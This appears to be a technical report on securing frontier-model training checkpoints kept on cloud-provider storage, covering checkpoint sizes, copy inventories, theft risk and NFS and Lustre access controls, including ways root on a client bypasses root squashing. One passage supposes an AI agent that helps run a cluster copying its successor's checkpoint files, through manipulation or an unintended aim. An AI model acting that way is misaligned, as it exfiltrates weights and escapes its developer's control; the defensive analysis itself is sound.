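# Protecting frontier training checkpoints on storage run by a cloud provider

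## What a checkpoint is and where it is stored

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, takes weeks or months on thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic). At regular intervals, the training software saves a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume from there if something breaks. Each full checkpoint contains the model as it was at that moment, and a long run produces many of them. When the developer rents its computers, another company often operates the storage where the checkpoints are kept.

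A thief therefore has more than one place to look. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model in its widely cited report on securing AI models, and one is to find an additional, less secure copy. Someone who can read a checkpoint doesn't need to break into the running cluster, however well the developer guards it.

### Weights and optimizer state

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model. RAND singled them out for protection because they combine the results of nearly everything expensive about developing a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, but still has to pay to run the model and needs some knowledge of its architecture, the layout of its calculations. The thief might be able to infer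 the architecture from the weights.

Optimizer state is a set of extra numbers that the training software keeps for each weight. The optimizer is the part of the software that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. Adam, a widely used optimizer, tracks two running figures per weight, called momentum and variance. A training run needs these to resume properly, but the finished model can run without them. They also take up most of the space in a checkpoint. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, measured 5.8 GB of weights and 35 GB of optimizer data for a model of 3 billion weights.

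The optimizer files also need protection, because they may well contain a second copy of the model at higher precision. Training software commonly calculates with weights rounded to 16 bits and keeps a more exact 32-bit copy for the adjustments. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the checkpoint system at the Chinese company ByteDance, counts that exact copy as part of the optimizer data. The figures for the 3-billion-weight model are consistent with this, since 35 GB comes to about twelve bytes per weight, enough for the exact weight plus Adam's two running figures. A rule that protects only the files labelled as model weights would miss this copy.

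A checkpoint also holds smaller items, such as the step number, the random-number state and the run's position in its training data. In ByteDance's system, these items include the paths to the source datasets and the proportions in which the run samples them, which would interest a competitor.

### Why training runs save so often

The GPUs in a large run work in lockstep, so one failed part can stop the whole job and lose all progress since the last checkpoint. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs, roughly one every three hours, according to figures collected in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, also published measurements from a system of 504 GPUs on which the developer Upstage trained a model of 102 billion weights in 2025. Runs there stopped about once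 every 56 hours.

How often to save is a trade-off with a standard formula, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. T. Daly later refined. Suppose each save costs a time δ, failures come on average every M hours, and the run saves every T hours. Saving then wastes a fraction δ/T of the run. Failures waste about T/2M, since on average a failure strikes halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when

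T = √(2δM).

With Lablup's estimates of 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval is about 45 minutes. The run saved roughly every two and a quarter hours for most of its length. The formula assumes that failures arrive at random, which Lablup found to be only roughly true. Even so, it is clear enough that faster saving and bigger, more failure-prone clusters both shorten the best interval and so lead to more checkpoints.

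Training can go wrong even when the hardware works. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, can suddenly jump. These spikes are hard to predict, and Maurya and colleagues regard returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the run as the most workable remedy. Developers therefore need to keep older checkpoints as well as the latest one.

Other jobs read checkpoints too. Evaluation jobs load them to test how good the model has become, and later training stages, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, start from them. Wan and colleagues counted how often, over six months, jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange a checkpoint because their GPU set-up differed from the one that wrote it. They found 1,870 cases when resuming pre-training, the first and longest stage, 13,080 when moving between stages, and 19,844 for evaluation. The count excludes restarts on an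 unchanged set-up, so it understates how often jobs load checkpoints to recover from failures. Still, it shows that at a large developer, many jobs besides the training run that writes the checkpoints need permission to read them.

### How software splits a checkpoint into shards

A large model does not fit into one GPU's memory, so developers put different layers on different GPUs and split single layers across several. They also run copies of the model in parallel on different data, and often spread the optimizer state across those copies. To save a checkpoint, each process writes the part it holds, and each resulting file is called a shard.

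The number of files grows quickly with scale. Maurya and colleagues counted 140 for their 3-billion-weight model on four GPUs. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single checkpoint can contain thousands of files at large scale.

A single shard gives a thief only a fragment of the model, but the software must be able to put the pieces back together. ByteDance's system does this with an index that lists which file holds each piece and where in the file it is, and it stores the index in the same place as the shards. Anyone who can read the whole directory therefore has both the shards and the index needed to reassemble them.

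### The path of one save

Saving a checkpoint starts in GPU memory, which holds the weights and optimizer state during training. These change only during the short update at the end of each training step, so the software can copy them out while the GPUs continue with the rest of the calculation.

A checkpoint goes first to host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that houses the GPUs. On the cluster that Lablup measured, each server set aside a buffer there when training began and reused it for every save. Presumably the last shard saved stays in the buffer until the next save overwrites it or something else clears it.

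The data may go from host memory to a disk inside the server, which is quick to write to but fails along with the server. Some designs also use memory for this intermediate step. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which servers keep small checkpoints of recent changes in their own memory and in that of other servers, while full checkpoints move to remote storage in the background. A defender who lists only the remote storage would overlook these small checkpoints.

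Lablup's cluster wrote from the memory buffer straight to remote storage, over a network separate from the one that connects the GPUs. The servers sent about 1.3 TB per save and the storage system received a matching amount, which is good evidence that all the saved data took this route.

The usual destination is a parallel file system: storage that spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. In the design that Gossman and colleagues describe, one kind of server keeps track of names and locations while others hold the contents, and the training machines talk to both. Four systems come up often:

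- Lustre is an open-source parallel file system with a long history on supercomputers.
- IBM Storage Scale is a commercial system that IBM earlier sold under the name GPFS.
- WEKA is a commercial system built around flash storage.
- VAST Data sells flash storage that many machines can share. Lablup's cluster reached it through NFS, a long-established protocol that makes remote storage look like a local folder.

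Fast storage is expensive, so developers often copy checkpoints they want to keep to an object store, which holds whole files under names and which programs reach by web requests. Amazon's S3 is the best-known example. Backups may add another copy elsewhere. In ByteDance's variant, the system moves checkpoint files from flash to slower hard disks after a set time but keeps their paths the same. Because users see no difference, someone auditing the storage could easily miss that the data is now on other machines.

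Loading a checkpoint reverses the path and also leaves traces. The operating system keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, so that it doesn't have to read them from storage again. Lablup saw signs that a restarted job was reusing data an earlier session had left there, which may have been training text, parts of a checkpoint or both. Either way, the data stayed in memory after the job that loaded it ended, which matters if the next job on that server belongs to someone else.

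### Who runs the storage

A provider is the company that operates a rented cluster and its storage, and a tenant is a customer whose work runs there. General cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs among many other services. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius, is a provider whose main business is renting out GPUs. Developers rent because a training cluster needs scarce chips, a suitable building and a very large supply of electricity, which take a lot of capital and often years to assemble. A provider that already has them lets a developer start sooner.

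Storage tends to come from the same provider as the GPUs, partly for speed. When jobs restarted on Lablup's 504-GPU cluster, which is small by frontier standards, they read checkpoints and training data at an average of about 151 GB per second. That is about 1.2 terabits per second, far more than an ordinary long-distance connection carries. A developer could keep its long-term copies elsewhere, but the working copies have to be near the machines that use them.

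Some developers run that nearby storage themselves. ByteDance, for example, rewrote the main parts of HDFS, an open-source file system, and added its own layer that checks who is requesting a file. A developer can also install its own storage software on rented servers. Its staff then manage the files, but the provider still controls the building and usually the hardware.

Alternatively, the provider runs a storage system that serves only one tenant. The cluster in Lablup's study comes close to this. SK Telecom ran the cloud, VAST Data managed the storage, Lablup was responsible for the management software, NVIDIA was responsible for the hardware, and Upstage developed the model. Loading data at the start of a job once took more than eight hours. The companies found the cause only after comparing measurements from every layer of the system, and their changes cut the wait to under eight minutes.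 Lablup says the companies shared monitoring data but does not mention shared access to the model's files. Still, the episode shows how a storage vendor's engineers can come to work close to a tenant's checkpoints, because the GPUs would have sat idle without their help.

The remaining arrangement is shared storage, in which the provider runs one large system and gives each customer a section of it. Customers share the same disks and administrators, and access rules in software keep them apart. A mistake in those rules can expose one customer's files to another, a risk that a single-tenant system largely avoids. The provider's own administrators still run the system in both arrangements.

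### Security levels and possible thieves

RAND's 2024 report also introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which many people now use as shorthand for how well a developer protects its weights. Each level names the attackers that a system should be able to stop, and includes the protections of the levels below it:

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort.
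- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do so, and in 2024 it judged even that out of reach. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, informally estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 as of May 2025.

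The levels rank attackers mainly by skill and resources, but for stored checkpoints the access an attacker already has matters just as much. Outside intruders have to get in first, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. Other tenants are already customers of the same provider and may share its storage. The provider's staff may hold administrative rights over the system that stores the files. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, and although its discussion of them centres on the developer's own employees, an administrator at the provider can have much the same access. SL2 is therefore too low a target for a developer that worries about its provider's staff.

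Some of the developer's staff have legitimate access to checkpoints because they need them for evaluation and further training. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Thiergart said that copies of the weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

She also argued that developers should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, may help run the cluster on which its successor is training. If its account can read the checkpoint directory, the agent can copy the files, just as an employee with that account could. It might do so because an outsider has manipulated it or because it is pursuing an aim its developer did not intend.

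## Counting the copies and the risk they add

To protect its checkpoints, a developer needs a list of every copy, with its location, contents and expected lifetime. It can draw up most of that list before training starts, because the number and size of the copies follow from the model's size, the precision of the saved numbers, the time between saves and the rule for deleting old ones. It can fill in the rest by checking what the storage actually holds.

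### The size of one checkpoint

Engineers usually estimate size in bytes per parameter, a parameter being one of the model's weights. With Adam, the exact weight, its momentum and its variance normally take 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each, so

checkpoint size = 12 bytes × number of parameters.

At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 840 GB, and one of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 TB. Many runs also save the rounded 16-bit weights, which add 2 bytes per parameter, so Han and colleagues count 14 bytes. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 16-bit weights, which take 2 TB for a trillion parameters.

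Published measurements fit the formula well. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 106.6 GB for a full checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, which is 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs performance tests, gives 912 GB for 70 billion parameters and 5.29 TB for 405 billion, or about 13 bytes per parameter. The difference may only be in the units, since a binary gigabyte is 7% larger than a decimal one. The consortium's figure for a trillion parameters, 15 TB, is somewhat high. Perhaps MLCommons rounded the model's size down, since the next version of the test has a category for 1.25 trillion, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*.

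Lockwood (2025), who works for VAST Data, also assumes 14 bytes in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*. His separate rule of thumb is 16 bytes, which may be borrowed from the memory that training needs. For an inventory, anything from 12 to 16 bytes is close enough.

The number of GPUs makes little difference to the size of a checkpoint, because the software needs to save only one of the replicas that a large run trains in parallel. Lablup's cluster held six replicas of the training state, but each save was 1,295 GB for 102 billion parameters, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, which is the size of one replica. Some set-ups produce larger checkpoints. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (Mazzie, 2026) lists the way a run splits its model among the things that can increase the size, so it helps to compare one real save with the formula before relying on it.

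Lower-precision optimizers make checkpoints smaller. If the software keeps the weights in 32 bits but stores momentum and variance in 16 bits each, a checkpoint takes 8 bytes per parameter, or 8 TB for a trillion parameters. With momentum and variance in 8 bits each, it takes 6 bytes per parameter. A smaller checkpoint still contains the weights, so it is no less sensitive and, if anything, is easier to steal.

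### An inventory for an assumed run

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model for 90 days and saves a 12 TB checkpoint every hour. The run makes 24 × 90 = 2,160 checkpoints, and keeping them all would take about 26 PB. If the developer keeps only the newest five and one from each day, about 95 remain at the end, taking up 1.1 PB.

An hourly save is a reasonable assumption for the copies that reach shared storage. Lockwood examined 40 production runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs, across 18 clusters at AI cloud providers. The runs wrote over 85,000 checkpoints to VAST's systems, an average of roughly 2,100 per run. One run, training a model he estimated at 800 billion parameters, wrote a new checkpoint every 40 minutes.

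MLCommons estimates a much faster pace. Its model uses a target of about 20 checkpoints between failures, which for 16,000 processors means one every 9.3 minutes, or 155 a day and nearly 14,000 over 90 days. Both rates could be right. Lockwood could see the shared storage but not the training servers, and he plausibly infers from his data that developers save often to disks inside the servers and copy only some of those saves to shared storage. A defender may therefore see only a fraction of the saves on the shared storage.

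The 95 checkpoints are also only a starting point, since other processes make further copies:

- Replicas are second copies that protect against losing the storage system, often in an object store.
- Snapshots are read-only records of a file system at one moment. A file that someone deletes afterwards stays readable in the snapshot until the snapshot expires.
- Evaluation copies let test jobs run on other machines without slowing the training run.
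- Conversions are new files made from a checkpoint for a particular use. The most sensitive kind drops the optimizer state and leaves only the weights, ready to run.

The table adds these copies to the assumed run. In this scenario, the developer copies each daily checkpoint to an object store, the file system takes a daily snapshot and keeps it for a week, and once a week someone makes a 16-bit weights-only file and sends a copy to an evaluation cluster.

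| Copies (all figures assumed) | Location | Number | Size of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest five and one a day | Parallel file system | 95 | 12 TB | 1,140 TB |
| Deleted saves still in snapshots | Parallel file system | up to 28 | 12 TB | 336 TB |
| Replicas of the daily checkpoints | Object store | 90 | 12 TB | 1,080 TB |
| Weekly weights-only files | Object store | 13 | 2 TB | 26 TB |
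| Evaluation copies of those files | Evaluation cluster | 13 | 2 TB | 26 TB |

The snapshot row covers the newest five checkpoints on each of seven days, minus the one the developer keeps anyway. Altogether there are about 240 copies of the model, two and a half times as many as the deletion rule suggests, and they take up 2.6 PB.

The 26 weights-only files make up 2% of the data, but a thief would probably prefer one to a full checkpoint, because each is a complete model at a sixth of the size. Storage teams tend to look at what uses the most space, so they may miss these files. The files are also easy to forget, because a researcher can make one by hand, whereas full checkpoints come from a training script with known settings.

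A useful inventory has a row for each set of copies and records the training step, the precision, whether the set contains the whole model, who operates the storage and when the copies expire. Each set also needs a separate list of who can read it. The developer can test the inventory by comparing the space the listed copies should take up with the space in use. If much more space is in use, somebody is keeping unlisted copies.

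### Two measured runs

Lablup's study allows a comparison of this kind. The training job ran on 60 of the cluster's 63 servers and saved to a VAST system with about 2.25 PB of space. Over 55 days, Lablup counted 523 saves. The interval changed as Upstage trained the model on longer and longer stretches of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Length of text | Typical interval | Saves |
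| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 2.23 hours | 466 |
| 32,000 tokens | 3.32 hours | 36 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.36 hours | 21 |

Dividing the total time by the 2.23-hour interval would have predicted 592 saves, about 13% too many, partly because the cluster wasn't training the whole time. The estimate is accurate enough for planning, but a developer who wants a complete list should take it from the logs.

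The run seems to have kept most of the checkpoints it wrote. The amount of data on the storage system rose from about 450 TB to 963 TB, and Lablup names accumulating checkpoints as the main cause. The run's 523 saves add up to about 677 TB, so the growth equals roughly three-quarters of everything it saved, or nearly 400 full checkpoints. This estimate is rough, since people will have added and deleted other files in the same period. Under the retention rule in the assumed run, only about 60 checkpoints would have remained, taking up less than 80 TB.

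The storage was still less than half full at the end, so nobody needed to delete anything to free up space. This is only one cluster, and its operators were studying performance, not secrecy. But it suggests that a developer who has never set a deletion rule probably has hundreds of old checkpoints.

Apertus used a different layout. It is an open model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained on Alps, a supercomputer that also serves climate research and other sciences. Its checkpoints needed no protection from theft because anyone may download the model, but a developer with a secret model might well use the same layout for speed.

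According to Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, the largest version has 70 billion parameters and took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours to train. The software saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, an interval the team chose with the Young–Daly formula. It also saved one shortly before each period of reserved computer time ended, so the next job could resume from it.

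In a scaling test on 4,096 GPUs, the system processed 723 tokens per second per GPU, with 16.8 million tokens per step. At that speed, 250 steps take about 24 minutes. If the whole run had kept the same speed and step size, it would have made some 3,700 checkpoints, totaling at least 3 PB at 12 bytes per parameter. The actual number will differ because the run's speed and GPU count varied.

Those checkpoints went to a 100 PB file system on hard disks. At first, other users' jobs had interfered with the run's access to shared storage, making its speed erratic. The team moved the training data to a smaller flash system, which handles many small reads well, and sent the checkpoints to the hard disks because large continuous writes don't need flash. This makes sense as engineering, but for a secret model it would put the most valuable files on a very large system, where 3 PB of checkpoints would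 take up only about 3% of the space and nobody, again, would have much reason to delete them.

Alps also had a separate group of machines with older GPUs, which the project used mainly to prepare data and to evaluate and run models. A developer who follows this pattern needs to give at least two sets of machines access to the weights. Alps administrators can move servers between research platforms by changing their labels in the management software, so the user of a machine can change without anyone touching the hardware.

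Coles and colleagues encountered copies in the page cache, which no storage inventory would show. On these servers, the cache could extend into the GPUs' own memory, and a software defect sometimes stopped the operating system from clearing it. The centre emptied the file caches before each job to free memory for training, and a later driver fixed the defect. Emptying the caches would also remove leftover checkpoint data before another tenant's job.

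### Tiered and layer-wise checkpoints

So far, a checkpoint has meant one complete set of files in one place. Newer designs change this, which makes the copies harder to count.

TierCheck, the system from Han and colleagues, keeps both full and small checkpoints in the servers' memory. It saves the full state at long intervals, such as every 100 steps. Each process keeps its shard in its own server's memory, sends a second copy to a neighbouring server in small pieces, and uploads a third to remote storage, so a run can recover quickly from small failures and still survive large ones. The small checkpoints in between contain compressed gradients, the corrections that training calculates at each step. After a failure, the software loads the last full checkpoint and replays the corrections.

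The gradient records are of little use to a thief without a full save to apply them to. The full saves are a greater risk because each exists in three copies, two in the servers' memory and one on remote storage. For a trillion-parameter model at 12 bytes per parameter, that is 24 TB in memory and 12 TB on remote storage. The total can temporarily be higher, because the software deletes an older save from memory only after every server has finished uploading the newer one.

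The share of the model on each server depends on the size of the cluster. The tests used four servers. If the software divides the state evenly, each of those servers holds its own quarter and its neighbour's quarter, so two well-chosen servers are enough to rebuild the whole model. With 1,000 servers, each would hold 0.2%. Training layouts that repeat the same shards across groups of servers would raise that share.

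TierCheck's clean-up could also leave files behind. The software adds a completion marker to the remote storage once all the shards of a full save have arrived. During recovery, it ignores any save without a marker, but the shards that did arrive may still be there. An inventory based on the training software's list of checkpoints could miss them. The clean-up steps listed in the paper remove old full saves from memory but not from remote storage, so the developer would need its own rule for deleting those.

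LayerCheck reduces the amount of data saved by usually checkpointing only some of the model's layers at a time. Sun and colleagues found that some layers change faster than others during the later stages of training. Their software adds up how much each layer has changed since its last save, and when the total passes a threshold, it saves that layer's weights and optimizer state. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save, and it makes one full checkpoint early on as a fallback. To recover, it combines the latest saved version of each layer.

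In a test where the software could save after every step, ordinary checkpointing of Qwen2.5-7B produced 1,692 full checkpoints totaling 180 TB. LayerCheck made 277 saves averaging 4.35 GB, or 1.2 TB in all. Most of those saves contained a single layer out of 31.

Together, those directories contain the whole model many times over, since 1.2 TB is about eleven full checkpoints' worth, though any one of them might look harmless. A model rebuilt from layers saved at different times also works. When Sun and colleagues restarted training from such a mixture, the final loss was within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's. They tested only the later stages of training, on one server with eight GPUs, and the savings may well be smaller in pre-training, where more of the model changes at once.

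With designs like these, each set of files from which someone could rebuild the model counts as a copy. The files in a set may be spread across several directories or systems, and all of them need the protection that a full checkpoint would get. A developer that deletes old layer-wise saves by date alone could remove the only saved version of a slow-changing layer and lose the ability to recover.

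### Do stored copies add risk?

There are four reasons to think that copies on disk make theft more likely, even though a running cluster already has the weights in its GPUs.

When training ends, the developer gives the GPUs other work or returns them to the provider, and the weights in their memory are lost, but the checkpoints stay in storage until someone deletes them. Engineers may want to keep some, for example to study how the model developed, a use that Gossman and colleagues mention. A developer can therefore have excellent security throughout a 90-day run and still have the model stolen a year later.

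Reading a stored copy puts no load on the GPUs and does not disturb training. To take weights from GPU memory, an intruder has to run software on the training servers, where one slow machine delays all the others and engineers watch the speed closely. A read from storage can still show up in network traffic. On Lablup's cluster, traffic from the storage system fell to almost nothing once a job had loaded its data, so a large read in the middle of training would have stood out to anyone watching that traffic. It would be much harder to spot during a restart, when the whole cluster is loading checkpoints, or on a system that many tenants use at once.

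The files are in documented formats. Widely used tools such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed can read and write them, including the information that shows how the shards fit together. Anyone who can load an open model has most of the skills needed to load these files. This is probably the weakest of the four reasons, since an attacker who could get into a frontier developer's storage could likely work out an undocumented format too.

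Finally, systems and people with no access to the GPUs, such as backup software, evaluation jobs and storage administrators, can often reach the stored copies. In Lockwood's survey, the storage company VAST could not observe the training servers, but it could tell how often 40 runs saved their checkpoints, and it estimated each model's size to within about 15%. This required only information about the traffic and the files, not the files' contents, and nothing in the survey suggests that VAST looked any further.

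A natural objection is that an intruder who controls the cluster has the weights anyway. This is correct as far as it goes. Such an intruder can usually read the checkpoint directory with the training job's own permissions, and removing old checkpoints would not keep the current model safe. The added risk comes from people who can reach the storage but not the cluster. If C stands for a theft through the cluster and S for a theft through stored copies, the chance that at least one occurs is

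P(C or S) = P(C) + P(S without C).

As an illustration, if the chance of theft in a given year is 5% through the cluster (C) and 4% through storage (S), and half of the thefts through storage would happen alongside a theft through the cluster, the total chance is 7%. Stored copies contribute 2 percentage points of that. After the run ends, C disappears but S remains. If the chance of S is then 2% a year, keeping the copies for three more years adds a risk of almost 6%.

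The objection is strongest when the storage serves only the training cluster, the same administrators run both, and no copies exist elsewhere. Nearly everyone who can reach the files can then also reach the GPUs, so P(S without C) is small. The objection is weakest in an arrangement like the assumed inventory, which has an object store and an evaluation cluster under separate management.

By the same reasoning, the risk of theft depends more on the number of storage locations than on the number of copies. A thief with access to the parallel file system can read all the checkpoints there, and the 95th adds very little to what the thief learned from the first. Suppose that each of the three locations in the inventory has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Treating all 240 copies as independent would give about 91%,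 which is far too high because copies in the same location are exposed together. Cutting the number of locations therefore does more to prevent a theft than deleting some of the checkpoints within one, though deleting them still makes it easier to know what is there.

Early checkpoints are worth less than the finished model, and a copy from the first week may well be worth very little. But the deletion rule in the assumed run always keeps the five newest checkpoints, so a thief who gets in during training can take a version only about an hour behind the current one. When the run ends, 15 of the 95 copies come from the last ten days.

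Even an unfinished copy can save a thief a great deal of money. A checkpoint from day 80 of the 90-day run represents about 89% of the computing, if the run went at a steady pace. Because it also contains the optimizer state, someone with enough GPUs and suitable data could continue training from there and pay only for the rest. Few criminals could do that for a trillion-parameter model, but a rival developer or a state might. A pre-training checkpoint can even be more useful than the finished model to someone who wants to misuse it, because the developer has not yet trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

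Any copy also loses value as newer models overtake it. The objection therefore supports protecting some checkpoints less strictly, or deleting them sooner, as long as the developer judges each copy by how close it is to the finished model, not by age alone. The last checkpoint before the end of pre-training may be months old when the model is released, but it is still one of the developer's most valuable files.

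## Listing who can read a stored checkpoint

Besides an inventory of where copies of its checkpoints are stored, a developer needs a list of the people and programs that can read the files at each location. The checkpoint folder's permissions don't identify all of them, because a storage administrator can change the permissions and someone with the physical disk can bypass them.

A useful entry names the party and their employer, and records how they reach the files, what they can read by default and which setting would change that. It should describe what the party can actually do, regardless of what the contract permits. Most of these details depend on how the storage system authenticates requests.

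### How file storage identifies a user

Linux gives every user account a numeric user ID and every group of accounts a numeric group ID. Each file has separate permissions for its owner, its group and everyone else. Suppose the training job runs under an account with user ID 1000, and only that account may open the checkpoint folder. This works well on a single computer because the operating system tracks which account started each program.

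A file server can't see the accounts on its clients, the machines that connect to it. In the basic form of NFS, the protocol Lablup's cluster used for storage, the client sends a user ID and group IDs with each request, and the server applies file permissions to those numbers. *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for NFS server settings, says this is the default and has no cryptographic security. In *Securing NFS*, Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, warns that a malicious or misconfigured client can send the wrong number and give a user access to someone else's files. Many Linux systems number ordinary accounts from 1000, so two people on different clients can have the same number by accident. Red Hat's *File permissions on exported file systems* explains that they can then change each other's files.

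The design suits a site where one trusted team runs every machine. Ordinary users can't choose their own number, since the client's operating system fills it in. By default, a Linux server also accepts such requests only from low-numbered network ports, which ordinary programs normally can't use. But anyone with root, the administrator account that controls a whole machine, can get around both restrictions. The only remaining restriction is the server's list of machines that may connect. If that list contains names instead of addresses, Red Hat points out that an attacker who controls the name server can substitute an unauthorised machine.

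Root squashing is the best-known protection against root on a client. The server treats any request from root, whose user ID is 0, as if it came from an account called "nobody" that owns no files. This stops root from opening files that only root may read and from leaving root-owned files on the server. It does not protect the checkpoint folder, because root can switch to any other account on the same machine and send requests under that account's user ID, including the training job's, which is 1000. Red Hat acknowledges that root on a client can reach any file on the share in this way. An auditor who finds root squashing switched on should therefore still list root among those who can read the checkpoint.

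The default also varies between products. Linux NFS servers squash root by default. According to AWS's *Lustre root squash*, Amazon's managed Lustre service leaves root squash off on new file systems, and customers who turn it on can exempt particular clients.

Kerberos, a login system in which a central server issues credentials, gives stronger protection. It makes the NFS server require cryptographic proof of the user's identity instead of relying on the user ID number in the request. An administrator can choose proof of identity alone (krb5), add protection against tampering (krb5i), or add both tamper protection and encryption (krb5p). With Kerberos, someone with root access to a machine cannot pose as the training account if that machine has never held the account's credentials.

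Kerberos helps less on the training servers. A job that runs for weeks needs valid credentials on every server it uses, and root on any of those servers could presumably use them too. Kerberos is therefore a good way to take test machines and other departments' servers off the list, but root on the training servers stays on it.

It is also a lot of work to run. Myklebust and Lever observe in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, an internet standard, that administrators must supply keys to every client, including short-lived ones, and that many sites still use bare user IDs partly for this reason. Their standard runs NFS over TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. With mutual TLS, each client uses a certificate to prove which machine it is, and the server can decide whether to accept user IDs from that machine. TLS doesn't prove which user is making a request, so root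 on an approved client can still act as any account whose user ID the server accepts from that machine.

Two details could leave a developer with less protection than it expects. By default, a Linux NFS server with TLS enabled still accepts clients that don't use TLS, so the administrator must explicitly require mutual TLS. The standard also defines TLS for NFS only over the TCP and UDP transports, not over RDMA, a faster method in which network cards move data directly between the memories of two machines. The storage network on Lablup's cluster supported RDMA, and a developer with similar equipment should find out which transport its storage traffic uses.

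A tenant on shared NFS storage may have its own volume, meaning a separate file system, or only a directory in a larger one. If a Linux server offers clients only a directory, it needs an extra check to confirm that each requested file lies inside that directory. The check is off by default because it causes trouble when people rename files. *exports(5)* describes the security implications of leaving it off as mild, but giving each tenant a separate volume removes the need for the check.

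### Lustre's client mapping and shared keys

Lustre has its own protocol and separates groups of clients with a feature called nodemap. An administrator sorts client machines into groups by network address and sets rules for each group. The rules can confine a group to one directory, as the Lustre Wiki's *UID/GID Mapping* explains, and can translate the user IDs its clients send.

The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Lustre specialists, gives an example of how servers can separate tenants' user IDs. Every tenant may use IDs 0 to 99,999 on its own machines. The servers add 100,000 to the first tenant's IDs and 200,000 to the second's, so user 1000 becomes 101,000 for the first tenant and 201,000 for the second, and the two no longer share files by accident. Because the servers do the translation, root on a client can't pick an ID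 outside its own tenant's range.

Two settings, "admin" and "trusted", can undo much of nodemap's protection. "Admin" leaves root unsquashed, and "trusted" lets clients use the file system's real user IDs without translation. Both are off by default. With both on, a group of machines has the same access as if nodemap did not exist. Lustre's operations manual requires this combination for the storage servers and also mentions it for backup machines and transfer points. Anyone drawing up an access list should ask which groups have both settings on, since root on any machine in those groups can read the checkpoint folder.

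In the Collective's example, tenants get "admin" without "trusted" so that each can manage permissions inside its own directory. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) describes roles, added in Lustre 2.16, that limit what such a local administrator may do. These roles cover particular operations, such as reading the file system's record of changes. They make sharing a file system safer, but root within the tenant can still read the tenant's own checkpoints.

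The administrator has to activate nodemap, and clients that fit no group fall into a default one. The Collective's example sets that default group to refuse all connections, which seems right for shared storage. However, the command that should reject unknown users for the first tenant names the second tenant, apparently by mistake. The mistake would probably have little effect here, because Lustre would squash most unknown users anyway. But such mistakes are easy to make, and a provider may repeat these commands for dozens of tenants, so the developer should ask to see the active settings rather than the set-up instructions.

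All of this depends on the client's network address being genuine. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) says servers can rely on the address if users have no root on the clients or if the system also uses strong authentication. A tenant that rents whole servers usually has root on them, so the first condition usually fails. The Collective's example relies on the network instead. Each tenant reaches the storage only through its own VLAN, a virtual network that the switches keep separate from the others. This can work well, but it depends on how the provider configures its switches.

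Lustre's shared keys are one form of the authentication Buisson means. The administrator installs a secret key on a tenant's clients and on the storage servers. A machine that uses another tenant's address will have the wrong key, so the servers reject it. By default, Lustre connections have no protection, including these keys. Lustre also supports Kerberos, and an administrator can save effort by installing the same credential on every client. According to the manual, a single compromised client then makes all of them insecure.

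Buisson and his colleagues are working on a version in which the key alone identifies the tenant. Staff could then move a tenant to different servers without updating a list of addresses. But the system would treat any machine with a copy of the key as the tenant's, unless someone had banned its address, so the list of people who can read the checkpoint would have to include everyone who can read the key file.

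According to the Lustre manual, removing a key blocks new connections, but established sessions continue until they expire, by default after seven days. The manual suggests one hour as a reasonable alternative. A developer that keeps the default should assume a departing team's machines can read the folder for another week, or ask the provider to disconnect the storage briefly, which ends the sessions.

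### From the training account to the disks

The training job's account can read everything it writes, and so can anyone who can run programs under that account or change the job's code. On many Linux systems, every other account can also read new files unless someone changes the default permissions, so both the folder's permissions and the job's settings for new files need checking. Developers often let evaluation jobs use the training account for convenience. A separate read-only account takes little effort to set up, and the developer can revoke it later without disturbing training.

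Anyone with root on a GPU node can read whatever any account on that node can read, along with the checkpoint data in the node's memory and on its local disk. Some of these people may work for the provider, particularly if it installs the operating system or runs management software on the machines. The most useful control is to limit which storage each node can reach. If evaluation nodes can reach only a folder of weights-only files, someone with root on those nodes can't read the optimizer state or the other checkpoints.

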